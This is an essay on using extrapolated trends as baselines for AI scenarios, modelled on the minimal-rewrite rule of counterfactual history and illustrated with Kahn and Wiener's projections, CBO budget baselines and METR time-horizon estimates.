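# Using extrapolated trends as the baseline for AI scenarios, on the model of the minimal-rewrite rule in counterfactual history

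## The minimal-rewrite rule in counterfactual history

Counterfactual history is the study of what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. Many scholars who write it follow the minimal-rewrite rule, which is to change as little of the known past as possible. Scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) are dated, step-by-step accounts of how the future might go. Their writers have no record of the future to stay close to, but they can extend measurements of how fast AI has grown and hold the result fixed as a baseline. They can then treat each departure from that baseline much as a historian treats a change to the past. How much to trust this method depends partly on how good the historians' rule is, and historians and philosophers disagree about that.

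### Where the rule comes from

A counterfactual is a conditional statement whose first half is false, such as "if X had happened, Y would have happened" when X did not happen. Philosophers call X the antecedent and Y the consequent. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, finds the form as early as Herodotus, who argued that Persia would have conquered Greece if the Athenians had not won at Salamis in 480 BCE. Historians who dislike such speculation still have trouble avoiding it, because almost any claim that X caused Y implies that Y would probably have turned out differently without X.

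The sociologist Max Weber made this link the centre of a 1905 essay, available in English in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*. Weber asked how historians pick out the causes that mattered from the endless conditions behind any event. He thought the decisive step was to imagine "one or a few" of the actual causes altered and ask whether one would still expect the same result. His example, taken from the historian Eduard Meyer, was the Battle of Marathon. Under Persian rule, Greece might have developed a priestly, religious culture, whose beginnings already existed in the mysteries and oracles. The Athenian victory instead opened the way to the worldly culture that produced Greek drama and history-writing. To judge that the priestly outcome was really possible, the historian needs facts about the situation (the oracles existed, and Persia used national religions as instruments of rule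 elsewhere) and general rules about how people tend to react in such situations.

The origin of the phrase is less clear. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, credits Weber with the words "minimal rewrites" and with the reason for them, which is that the more an author changes the values, goals and circumstances in which people acted, the harder it is to predict what they would have done. Levy traces the term to Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, and later writers argue over their version of the rule. It is one of their six criteria for judging counterfactuals, and the philosopher Veli Virmajoki reproduces it in a blog post, *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (2020). The rule is to choose antecedents that require "altering as few 'well-established' historical facts as possible", which excludes, for example, a scenario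 in which Napoleon has missiles.

That wording covers only the starting point. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, reads the rule as having two parts. The starting point must be plausible given what we know about the period, and the steps from there to the ending must agree with the actual record and with sound general principles. Tetlock and Belkin's example of a bad step is the claim that the United States would have invaded Cuba if the Soviet Union had not put missiles there. The starting point is acceptable, but the claim fails because American leaders had no intention of invading and had rejected the idea because of its costs.

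### Small changes and miracles

Lebow treats the minimal-rewrite rule as a rule of thumb. A counterfactual is more plausible when it makes fewer and smaller changes to history and takes fewer steps and less time to get from those changes to the result. To explore how the Cold War would have ended without Ronald Reagan, it is better to move John Hinckley's bullet a few millimetres in 1981 than to invent an elaborate chain of events that leads to Reagan losing the 1980 election.

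The arithmetic of probability supports the preference for few steps. If an ending depends on a chain of steps, its probability is the product of each step's probability, given the steps before it. Lebow's deliberately far-fetched example is a world in which Mozart lives to sixty-five and invents a style that holds back romanticism, which weakens nationalism and so spares Europe both world wars. If every step in a chain had an even chance, the ending would have a probability of about 3 percent after five steps and less than half a percent after eight.

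Lebow uses two twentieth-century cases to illustrate the distinction the rule draws. On 28 June 1914 an accomplice of Gavrilo Princip tried to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand on the way to Sarajevo's city hall, and missed. Later the cars at the head of the procession took a wrong turn and had to back up, which stopped the archduke's car in front of Princip. He fired twice at point-blank range. For Franz Ferdinand to survive, the procession need only have halted after the first attempt or kept to its planned route. Lebow calls his survival a plausible-world counterfactual.

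John Mueller argued that the superpowers would have kept the peace during the Cold War even without nuclear weapons, because they were broadly satisfied with the status quo, remembered the Second World War, and knew how destructive another large conventional war would be. But removing the bomb from history means rewriting about a century of science and politics. Lebow calls this a miracle counterfactual, a term he takes from the political scientist James Fearon. A small change could plausibly have moved the date of the bomb, but not prevented it altogether. Removing the bomb would also change later events. Mueller keeps the Cuban missile crisis, but Khrushchev would have had little reason to ship conventionally armed missiles to Cuba, since they could not have deterred an American invasion and might have provoked one.

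Small changes can also have wide effects, so counting them is not enough. A Nixon victory in 1960 looks like a small rewrite, because he lost by a tiny margin, but it might have prevented the Cuban missile crisis altogether. A president hawkish enough to bomb the missile sites in 1962, where Kennedy chose a blockade, might well have sent American forces into the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Had Castro fallen then, there would have been no communist Cuba to receive the missiles. Lebow therefore ranks the nature of the changes above their number. Several small, realistic changes can make a better counterfactual than a single change that nobody could believe or that needs many further changes to produce its result.

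### What the rule protects against

E. H. Carr dismissed what-if history as a parlour game. As Levy summarises the charge, writers choose their turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what came next, and arrange both to suit their own politics. Levy calls the results "counterfactuals of convenience". Some classicists similarly read Livy's claim that Rome would have beaten Alexander the Great as a veiled criticism of the great-man view of history, and possibly of Augustus. The main use of the minimal-rewrite rule is to make such counterfactuals harder to write. An author who may change anything can reach any ending, so readers learn only which ending the author wanted. If every change has to be small and well grounded in the period, some endings become very hard to reach.

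Niall Ferguson's *The Pity of War* (1999) suggests that if Britain had stayed out of the First World War, even for a matter of weeks, the Continent could have become something like today's European Union. The starting change is modest, but Lebow objects that Germany would then have to defeat Russia as well as France, organise Europe so that other nations benefit, reconcile them to its dominance, want no further wars or colonies, and become something like the liberal country it is today. Ferguson gives no chain of reasoning for any of these steps. A reader who checked only the starting change would miss this problem.

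The protection is far from complete, because "minimal" has no settled meaning. The philosopher Helen Zhao, in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, points out that the rule leaves open which facts should change least. Peter Bowler's *Darwin Deleted* (2013) removes one man from history, which sounds minimal, and concludes that natural selection would have played a much smaller part in nineteenth-century biology. Robert Richards objected that someone else, perhaps Alfred Russel Wallace, would probably have developed a very similar theory. On his view, Bowler had implicitly changed Darwin's contemporaries as well as removing Darwin. Tetlock and Belkin themselves worried that each school of thought could keep its own favourite supporting counterfactuals, and the rule does little to prevent this when the schools disagree about the facts.

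Zhao nonetheless defends the rule, because a historian can isolate the effect of one factor only if it can vary without changing many others. Some outcomes are too deeply embedded for this. Sauropod dinosaurs grew gigantic through accumulated changes in body shape, egg-laying and pressure from predators, and nobody can remove the size and leave the rest unchanged. Such outcomes also take the most rewriting to undo. If she is right, an author who keeps the rewriting small will tend to work on parts of the past where one thing can change at a time. She offers this as a hypothesis to check case by case, and the Nixon example suggests that the checking is necessary.

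### Must the starting change be plausible?

Martin Bunzl argued in a 2004 article, which Virmajoki quotes with approval, that if the aim is to understand what difference an event made, whether it could plausibly have gone otherwise "doesn't really matter".

Virmajoki's argument for this uses the example of a barometer. The statement "had the reading dropped, a storm would have come" is true if the reading dropped because the air pressure fell, and false if someone pushed the needle down with a finger. Only pushing the needle shows that the barometer has no effect on the weather. But in an abandoned house, a storm is a much more likely reason for the needle to fall than a finger. An author who insists on the most plausible way of changing the reading will therefore wrongly conclude that the barometer affects the weather.

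The remedy comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who defines an intervention as a change to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. The historian stipulates the intervention and follows the consequences. To ask what would have happened if Arthur Eddington had not observed starlight bending around the sun in 1919, the observation that made Einstein famous, one can suppose that clouds covered the telescope, without first estimating the chance of clouds. Virmajoki thinks that people who demand a plausible start have stopped asking what follows from C and are instead asking what follows from D, the likeliest circumstances in which C would have come about. His 2020 post adds that D would then need its own likeliest circumstances, and so on without end.

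This seems right for the uses it covers, which concern causes. Robert Fogel calculated that the American economy would have been only slightly smaller in 1890 without railways. Readers can learn from the calculation how much railways contributed without believing that nineteenth-century Americans might have failed to build them. Mueller's world without the bomb is legitimate on the same grounds, as a test of the theory that nuclear weapons kept the peace, and Lebow himself defends miracle counterfactuals for this purpose. Levy adds that they can expose double standards. The author changes the identity of the victims of an atrocity and asks whether the reader's judgement changes too.

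The objection does not apply to questions about how easily things could have gone otherwise. The claim that the First World War depended on a wrong turn in Sarajevo is a claim about plausibility, so a miracle cannot support it. Virmajoki accepts this. In the same post he keeps the rule for showing that an outcome was contingent, and also as practical advice, because a far-fetched change leaves the historian with no comparable cases to reason from. The objection also does not apply to the steps that follow the initial change. Fogel supported his result partly by arguing that without railways Americans would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster replied that a country able to build cars early would have been able to build railways. His reply holds regardless of how the railways are removed from the scenario.

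People who write about AI ask both kinds of question. Someone who asks what would follow if the supply of AI chips stopped growing in 2028 can assume this without explaining it, but someone who describes how the next five years could go must, like the historian of Sarajevo, give a reason for each turn of events.

### Scenarios, trends and what AI researchers measure

A scenario need not be a forecast. Lebow reports that before the year 2000, New York City rehearsed its response to widespread computer failures that officials were confident would not occur. They treated the exercise as a set of "future counterfactuals" from which they could still learn. People may likewise write an AI scenario because the events it describes are dangerous or instructive, even if they don't think those events are the most likely.

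A trend is a regular pattern in a series of measurements over time, such as growth by the same percentage every year. To extrapolate is to continue the series past the last measurement by a stated rule. Steady percentage growth is most easily summarized by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate. A quantity that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, while one that doubles every year grows 32-fold.

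Three kinds of series matter most for AI. The first is compute, the computing power used to build and run AI systems. Researchers measure it by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, the number of chips a company owns, or the electrical power its data centres can draw.

Capability is what the models can do. Researchers commonly measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which each model gets a score. Because a score cannot rise above 100 percent, some researchers instead estimate a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. They measure a task's length by the time a skilled human would need to do it.

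Adoption is how widely people and firms use AI. Surveys measure the share of firms or workers who report using it, and developers' revenue is a rougher measure of the amount of use. Some of these measures are more objective than others. A count of operations is close to a physical quantity, while a benchmark score depends on who picked the problems, and a survey result can change with the wording of the question.

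Historians have also used projected trends. To find out which age groups in Britain had the heaviest losses in the First World War, Jay Winter used prewar life-insurance data to calculate what death rates would have been from 1914 to 1918 had peace continued. He then measured the war's toll as the difference between these and the actual death rates. An author writing in 2026 about 2030 has no actual figures to compare with, only a projection, something close to what Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener in 1967 called a surprise-free projection. Somebody has to choose the data series, the years and the rule for extending it, and the result may turn out to be wrong. The motorcade in Sarajevo, by contrast, took the wrong turn whatever any historian would like to argue. Can a projected trend still constrain a scenario writer the way the record constrains a historian?

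## Putting a projection in place of the historical record

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation, tried to describe the world up to the year 2000. Their essay appeared in *Toward the Year 2000*, an issue of the journal *Daedalus*. The essay is still a useful model of how to make a baseline out of trends, partly because Kahn and Wiener were open about how much they had to invent.

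### Kahn and Wiener's procedure

They started with thirteen trends that they expected to last at least another thirty-three years, and called them together the "multifold trend". Statisticians can measure some of these, such as population growth, literacy and urbanization. Others, such as the claim that cultures were becoming more worldly, depend on a reading of several centuries of Western history.

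Kahn and Wiener then divided the century into thirty-three-year blocks and asked what a sensible observer would have projected at the start of each. An observer in 1900 could see Britain and France losing ground to Germany, the United States, Russia and Japan, and would probably have taken Western dominance and parliamentary government for granted. The next thirty-three years brought the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, the Great Depression and the rise of communism and fascism. Kahn and Wiener concluded that probably nobody speculating in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of what followed.

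They still built statistical baselines for population, literacy, energy, military strength and gross national product (GNP, roughly the value of what a country produces in a year). For the ten major countries, they projected a range instead of a single path. US GNP was about $692 billion in 1965, and they thought it could be anywhere from less than $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion in 2000.

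From this material Kahn and Wiener selected a "surprise-free" projection, a set of extrapolations that continue smoothly from the present and fit both the long trends and current expectations. Economists already had the "naive" projection, which only continues current tendencies. Kahn and Wiener also included the theory and evidence that shaped expectations at the time. Their naive projection of world population in 2000 was about 7.2 billion, while their surprise-free projection was 6.4 billion. So the baseline contained a good deal of judgement before anyone had written a scenario.

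Next they combined the likeliest projections into one coherent, more detailed account, the "standard world". It grouped countries by income, with the United States, Japan and much of Western Europe at the top and China, India and Brazil still only partly industrialised. It also assumed that trade would move freely by sea and that the older states would hardly change their borders, neither of which could be read off a graph.

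Finally, Kahn and Wiener wrote eight "canonical variations" in three groups. In the first group, the world is more integrated than in the standard world, with more consultation and arms control. In the second, it is nearly as peaceful but countries look inward. In the third, there is more disorder, for example with a dynamic communist movement and weakening confidence in democracy. Kahn and Wiener warned that reality would mix these themes. They kept every variation fairly close to the surprise-free projection, and even the disordered worlds contain no large war between the main powers. Comparing all eight would therefore show little about how much depended on assuming no such war.

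### The least surprising future is still unlikely

Kahn and Wiener defined the surprise-free projection as one that seems "less surprising than any other specific possibility". This compares it only with other specific possibilities. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. But that sequence has a probability of only about 0.6 percent, and on average four of the ten tosses come up tails. Similarly, a surprise-free projection may be more likely than any other equally detailed future, but the world will still almost certainly depart from it.

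Kahn and Wiener wrote that it would be very surprising if thirty-three years passed without many political and technological surprises. Their projection excluded wars, revolutions, famines, depressions, new mass movements and a China growing at 10 percent a year (close to the rate China later reached). By their own account, such events had dominated the century until then.

They also admitted that over long periods the probabilities look nearly flat, so no course of events stands out. An author then has to choose almost arbitrarily among plausible futures and to some extent "make them up". They compared this to the problem of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal heaps of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Fred Iklé, in another essay in the same issue of *Daedalus*, used the same example to argue that people who choose between options that look equal tend afterwards to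 play up the evidence for their choice and play down the evidence against it. If he is right, an author who adopts a baseline only to have somewhere to start may end up believing it.

On Kahn and Wiener's account, the projection provides a norm for comparison and disagreement. Kahn and Martel (1974) made the same point in a later research memorandum, *Hudson Standard World #1*, which presented a new surprise-free projection as a way to draw out and organise disagreements. They reported that some of their own colleagues disagreed with parts of it. They wrote that they would not be surprised if things turned out differently, but would be much less surprised if events went more or less as they had indicated. Their new projection was not a straight continuation of the past either. They expected the growth rate of world population to peak between about 1975 and 1985, and the population curve to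 flatten over the following century or two.

Daniel Bell, the sociologist who chaired the commission, was warier of trends. In one of the discussions that *Daedalus* printed, he said that the members of Futuribles, a forecasting project in Paris, "came to distrust using extrapolation for anything but the barest kind of baseline". He thought the main limitation of *Recent Social Trends*, a study that an American presidential commission had produced in the early 1930s, was that its research director cared only about series of measurements over time. Iklé had reread the study and was impressed by how closely its projections resembled those of 1965. Bell agreed that it had foreseen many later problems, but added that a change in scale can at some point produce a very different kind of situation. Training compute, for example, could grow exactly on trend and still produce an AI model that does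 something no earlier model could do.

Bell's "barest kind" of baseline seems better suited to counting departures than the standard world. A reader can check whether a scenario departs from a baseline of a few measured series. But if the baseline also includes open seas, stable borders and the author's view of cultural change, many of the departures will only be departures from the author's opinions.

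### Scenarios and counterfactuals as one family

Later writers noticed that scenarios and historical "what ifs" have much in common. The political scientist Steven Weber discussed the two together in "Counterfactuals, Past and Future", a chapter in Tetlock and Belkin's 1996 volume. He valued them mainly for challenging people's assumptions about causes, and less for proving anything.

He also helped write scenarios. *Five Scenarios of the Israel-Palestinian Relationship in 2002* followed up a report he published in 1997 on prediction and the Middle East peace process. The team treated each scenario as a chain of reasoning and expected that some links would almost certainly work differently than they had supposed. They could then use later events to find where the reasoning had gone wrong. They planned to revise the scenarios over the years, hoping to learn whether analysts respond mainly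 to arguments or to history as it happens. Historians cannot check a counterfactual against later events, because nobody will observe a 1914 in which the archduke's car took the planned route.

Booth, Rowlinson and colleagues (2009), in *Scenarios and counterfactuals as modal narratives*, call scenarios and counterfactuals "modal narratives", meaning stories about what is possible or necessary in the past or the future. They complain that people who write about scenarios tend to avoid extended discussion of what they assume about causation, possibility and necessity. The complaint seems fair if one compares the futures literature with historians' long quarrel over which changes to the past a counterfactual can legitimately start from.

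In *Looking backward to the future*, Bendor, Eriksson and Pargman (2021) argued that every such exercise, whether about the past or the future, begins with a "what if" question, and that people should treat the past as open and plural, much as they treat the future. They borrowed the philosopher David Lewis's phrase "asymmetry of openness" for the contrast people draw between an open future and a fixed past. They want to weaken that contrast so that the present seems less inevitable. This is a reasonable aim, but it does not help anyone who wants a constraint, because the minimal-rewrite rule works only if most of the past stays fixed.

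Virmajoki drew a narrower comparison in *On Scenarios* (2022). He argued that counterfactual histories and future scenarios both involve reasoning from particular details and general principles, and that some claims are much easier to follow through than others. Clouds in 1919 would plainly have prevented Eddington's observation. It is much harder to say what would have happened if Eddington had not been a pacifist, because somebody else might have made the observation later, and Einstein's theory might have seemed less important without Eddington's work.

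Claims about the future vary in the same way. If the equipment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, fails, it will produce no significant results. It is harder to say whether a different group of scientists would find something different. But Virmajoki noted that writing about the future has one disadvantage, because its turning points are decisions and situations whose nature people cannot forecast.

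### Comparing a projection with the record

A historian who writes that Princip shot Franz Ferdinand is relying on witnesses, while a forecaster who writes that some quantity will reach a certain level in 2030 is relying on a calculation. Morley (2018), in *Counterfactualism and Anticipation*, does point out that knowledge of the past is less secure, and more a matter of argument, than people who use it for forecasting assume. But historians can sometimes settle a dispute by going back to the archive, which nobody can do for 2030. The projection also inherits any errors in the past measurements and adds the uncertainty of the rule that extends them.

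The record also follows one course, while an honest projection covers a range. A story in which the archduke survives 1914 departs from the record, but a scenario could put American GNP in 2000 anywhere between about $1,500 billion and $4,000 billion and stay within Kahn and Wiener's range. Forecasters often express the spread as an error band, the range within which a series would fall, at a stated probability, if the trend continued. Readers tend to forget that last condition. At one of the meetings reported in *Daedalus*, the scientist Roger Revelle recalled a 1935 projection that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990. The country already had about 190 million in 1965. The man who organised the work had said that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but according to Revelle, everybody accepted the figure and ignored the condition.

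A history with no rewrites is what actually happened, so its probability is 1. A scenario with no departures from the trend is more like ten heads in a row from a coin weighted toward heads. Adding one particular surprise will usually make the scenario less likely, just as any single sequence with a tail in it is less likely than ten heads. But a future with no surprises at all is not typical. The number of departures measures how much the author has to explain, not how probable the scenario is, and a scenario with none can still be unrealistic.

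Scenarios may also lack a single starting point. Lebow's best examples depend on one event, such as a bullet that moves a few millimetres, and a critic can ask whether that event was a small change. Some AI scenarios are similar, such as one in which a war cuts off the supply of advanced chips in 2028. In others, growth in several series speeds up a little each year, so the scenario has no particular date at which it leaves the baseline. Kahn and Wiener's variations are of this kind, since each starts from a theme such as "a dynamic Europe or Japan". A critic then has to compare the scenario's whole path with the baseline, and may find that no single year looks strange although the end point is far off trend.

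Finally, a projection, unlike the record, can change what it describes. Iklé reminded the commission that some prophecies are self-fulfilling, as when a central banker predicts a fall in the market and so causes one, and others are self-defeating, as when a forecast of a population explosion prompts people to prevent it. Daniel Patrick Moynihan gave an example from his own work. When he and his colleagues drafted the Democratic Party's platform in 1960, they collected ideas and dismissed questions about cost. In 1964 they had projections of the economy and of federal revenue, which left about $5.5 billion a year for new programmes. The projections became one of the reasons for the spending. "We had to spend the money," Moynihan said, since leaving it unspent would have held back the economy.

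A projection could easily affect what happens in AI, too. A company that sees a steep projection of its competitors' computing power may order more chips and so help the projection come true, while a government that sees the same projection may restrict the chips.

### A baseline fixed by rule

American budget officials have dealt with most of these problems for decades. The cost of a bill is the difference between the budget with the bill and the budget without it, and nobody can observe either one in advance. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates these costs for Congress, therefore publishes a ten-year baseline under rules that Congress mostly set in a 1985 law. For taxes, CBO generally assumes that current law will take effect as written, so the 2026 baseline leaves out a tax cut that expires at the end of 2025. For some spending the rules differ, and CBO assumes that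 large benefit programmes such as food stamps will continue even if their legal authority is due to run out. CBO does not present the baseline as a forecast of what Congress will do, and Congress often does something else.

In 2025 the choice of baseline became a political fight. Many of the tax cuts Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of the year, and Republicans wanted to make them permanent. In late June, CBO estimated that the Senate's version of their bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits from 2025 to 2034, compared with current law. Senate Republicans instead measured the bill against current policy, a baseline in which the expiring tax cuts continue. Against that baseline, CBO estimated that the same bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion.

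Both estimates were of the same bill, and the government would have borrowed the same amount under either. The current-policy baseline already contained about $3.8 trillion of lost revenue, so extending the tax cuts appeared to cost nothing. The baseline also mattered for procedure, because Republicans were using a process that lets a simple majority pass a budget bill but bars provisions that add to deficits after the period the bill covers. Permanent tax cuts would have had trouble passing that test if measured against current law.

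Both sides had reasonable arguments. Republicans could say that most people's tax rates would stay the same, and that CBO already assumed expiring benefit programmes would continue. Democrats replied that Congress had kept down the official cost of the 2017 law by making the tax cuts temporary. Either baseline would have been defensible if Congress had used it both times. Congress instead used current law in 2017 and current policy in 2025, which let it leave most of the cost of the tax cuts after 2025 out of both estimates.

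Suppose that spending on AI data centres has been doubling every year. One author takes continued doubling as the baseline, much like a current-policy budget baseline. Another counts only the data centres that companies have already contracted to build, which is closer to a current-law baseline. If spending levels off in 2028 in their scenarios, the first author has to explain why, but the second may not. If it keeps doubling, the second author has to explain where the money comes from. Either baseline can be reasonable, but an author who switches between them, even without meaning to, can make almost any scenario look as if it follows the trend.

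A forward baseline can be fixed only by fixing the rule that generates it. The author has to name the data series, the years of data and the method of extending the series, preferably before knowing how a particular scenario will fare, and then apply the same rule to rival scenarios. Anyone can then redo the calculation and get the same line. The rule constrains the author less than the historical record would, because the author could have chosen another, but it does prevent quietly moving the line to suit the story.

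Because new data arrive, a rule applied in 2025 and again in 2026 will usually give different baselines. CBO revises its baseline regularly, and Kahn drew a new one within seven years. A practical solution is to date each version and keep the old ones. The version from early 2025 can then show whether a scenario written at that time assumed a break in a trend, given the data its author had. Whether the scenario is still believable in late 2026 depends on what has happened since, and one that departed sharply from the old baseline may fit the new one.

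## Choosing the trend: which measure, which years, which curve

An author who agrees to generate the baseline by a fixed rule still has to choose the rule. "The trend continues" can mean that a quantity rises by the same amount every year or by the same percentage, and the percentage depends on how many years of data the author uses. These choices can change the date of an event in a scenario by years, as with the time horizons that METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, estimates for AI models.

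The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe METR's procedure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR collected 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and timed software engineers on them, typically with about four attempts per task. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure. AI models then attempted the same tasks several times each. For each AI model, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success $p$ to the task's length in human time $t$:

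$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$

Here $\alpha$ is larger for more capable AI models, and $\beta$ is larger when success falls more quickly as tasks get longer. At a 50 percent success rate the left side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, it is about four minutes.

### Five ways to continue a series

In the formulas below, $y_0$ is the latest measured value and $t$ is the time since then.

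The simplest rule is no change, $y(t) = y_0$. It suits quantities that wander up and down without direction, and it is a useful check on more elaborate rules, which ought to predict better. With constant increments, $y(t) = y_0 + at$, the series gains the same amount $a$ every year. Constant growth, also called exponential growth, follows $y(t) = y_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$, where $D$ is the doubling time. People usually mean exponential growth when they refer to the trend in AI.

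A logistic curve looks like constant growth at first and then levels off below a ceiling $K$:

$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + (K/y_0 - 1)\,e^{-kt}}$

While $y$ is far below $K$, it doubles about every $0.69/k$. When it reaches half of $K$, its percentage growth has fallen to half the original rate. Logistic curves are a natural choice for the share of firms that use AI, which cannot exceed 100 percent. But for a time horizon, nobody knows $K$, and early data contain almost no information about it. At a horizon of 16 hours, a series with a ceiling of 4,000 hours grows only 0.4 percent more slowly than one with no ceiling.

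In superexponential growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes $D$ and each later one takes a fraction $r$ less time than its predecessor. The doublings then take $D$, $D(1-r)$, $D(1-r)^2$ and so on, and the first $n$ of them together take

$T_n = D\,\frac{1-(1-r)^n}{r}$

As $n$ grows, $(1-r)^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds $D/r$. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each takes 10 percent less time than the last, the series becomes infinite after 40 months. With 1 percent instead of 10, it takes 400 months, but the date still exists. One can also write the curve as

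$y(t) = y_0\left(1 - \frac{rt}{D}\right)^{-q}$, with $q = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-r)}$

which makes $q$ about 6.6 when $r$ is 10 percent. Not every superexponential curve has such a date. If the logarithm of the series itself grows exponentially, doublings keep getting shorter but the series stays finite at every date.

An infinite value normally means that a formula has broken down, but an infinite time horizon could mean that the AI model has an even chance of completing a task of any length. Some people also expect the horizon to get easier to extend as it grows, since a worker who can run a six-month project may need few new skills to run a twelve-month one. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, used a superexponential curve for time horizons. The argument for such a curve is reasonable, but it doesn't supply a value for $r$, and the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends entirely on $r$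 and $D$.

### From 16 hours to a work year

METR's tracker *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. A work year of about 2,000 hours is 125 times as long as 16 hours, or just under seven doublings ($\log_2 125 \approx 6.97$).

How long seven doublings take depends first on which years of data the trend is fitted to. Version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon estimates, released in January (METR 2026), gave doubling times of 196.5 days for the data since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. The table applies each of these, and the other curves, to the same starting point.

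| Rule | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | never | none |
| Constant increments of 21 hours a year | about 93 years | 2119 |
| Constant growth, data since 2019 | 1,369 days | December 2029 |
| Constant growth, data since 2023 | 911 days | September 2028 |
| Constant growth, data since 2024 | 617 days | November 2027 |
| Logistic, 88.6-day doublings at first, ceiling at 4,000 hours | 705 days | February 2028 |
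| Superexponential, 4 months for the first doubling, each 10 percent shorter | about 21 months | December 2027 |

The increment of 21 hours a year is the rate of increase from OpenAI's GPT-5, at 214 minutes in August 2025, to Mythos Preview seven months later. It applies the rule "the same gain every year" literally to the hours, though nobody proposes it as a baseline for time horizons.

All three constant-growth rows continue the same series, yet they differ by more than two years. The longest window includes the most variation, but it reaches back to GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, and METR had to take the earliest values from its older task suite. The shortest window is closest to current AI development practice but contains the fewest models, so a couple of unusual releases could change its slope a good deal.

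The superexponential curve and the curve with a constant 88.6-day doubling time reach a work year within about three weeks of each other. The superexponential curve starts more slowly, with a first doubling that takes 4 months, but its doubling time shrinks to 88.6 days around the fourth doubling and is shorter from then on. After 40 months it has become infinite, while the constant-growth curve has reached roughly 220,000 hours, or 110 work years. An author whose story ends at the work year could use either curve, but one whose story continues to 2029 would have to choose between them.

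All of these dates depend on time horizons above 16 hours, where METR says measurements with its version 1.1 tasks are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take humans 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. Its progress report for February 2026 described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best AI models could already do almost all of it. A projection to 2,000 hours therefore extends to 125 times the longest horizon METR considers it can measure reliably.

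METR replaced part of its measure in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but AI models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A scenario that needs AI models to choose research directions can therefore use the coding trend as its baseline only if it argues that this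 ability improves along with coding.

### Same AI models, different horizons

Another choice is which success rate to use. METR (2026) warned that a 50 percent time horizon does not mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more. The technology writer Ramez Naam puts Mythos Preview's horizon at about 4 hours for an 80 percent success rate.

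Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also compares benchmark horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal research tasks. At 80 percent success, he finds a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If both measures grew at the same speed, it would delay every projected date by about 15 months at the 88.6-day doubling time. Naam thinks they grow at different speeds, because the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026.

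Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while an expert in the field can sometimes do it up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside an AI company. That could explain much of a 33-fold gap but not all of it, and it would not explain a widening gap. The companies' own tasks are the more relevant measure for a scenario about AI companies automating their own research, even though there are only months of data and the companies choose what to publish.

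### When the yardstick changes

A series can bend because the world changed or because the measurement did. METR's January 2026 update is an example of the second. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, and the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The AI models had not changed, but the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Lowering the early points and raising the later ones made the trend steeper. METR preferred the new tasks, though it thought they probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

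Two months later METR corrected an error in its statistical model, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, which sets the fastest trend back by roughly a month and the slowest by two. That delay is small for a scenario, but the change of tasks has a large effect. At 165 days per doubling, the work year would arrive in May 2029 rather than September 2028.

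Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data and found a subtler problem. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI models by the same amount. They replaced this straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the models, which was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's line did.

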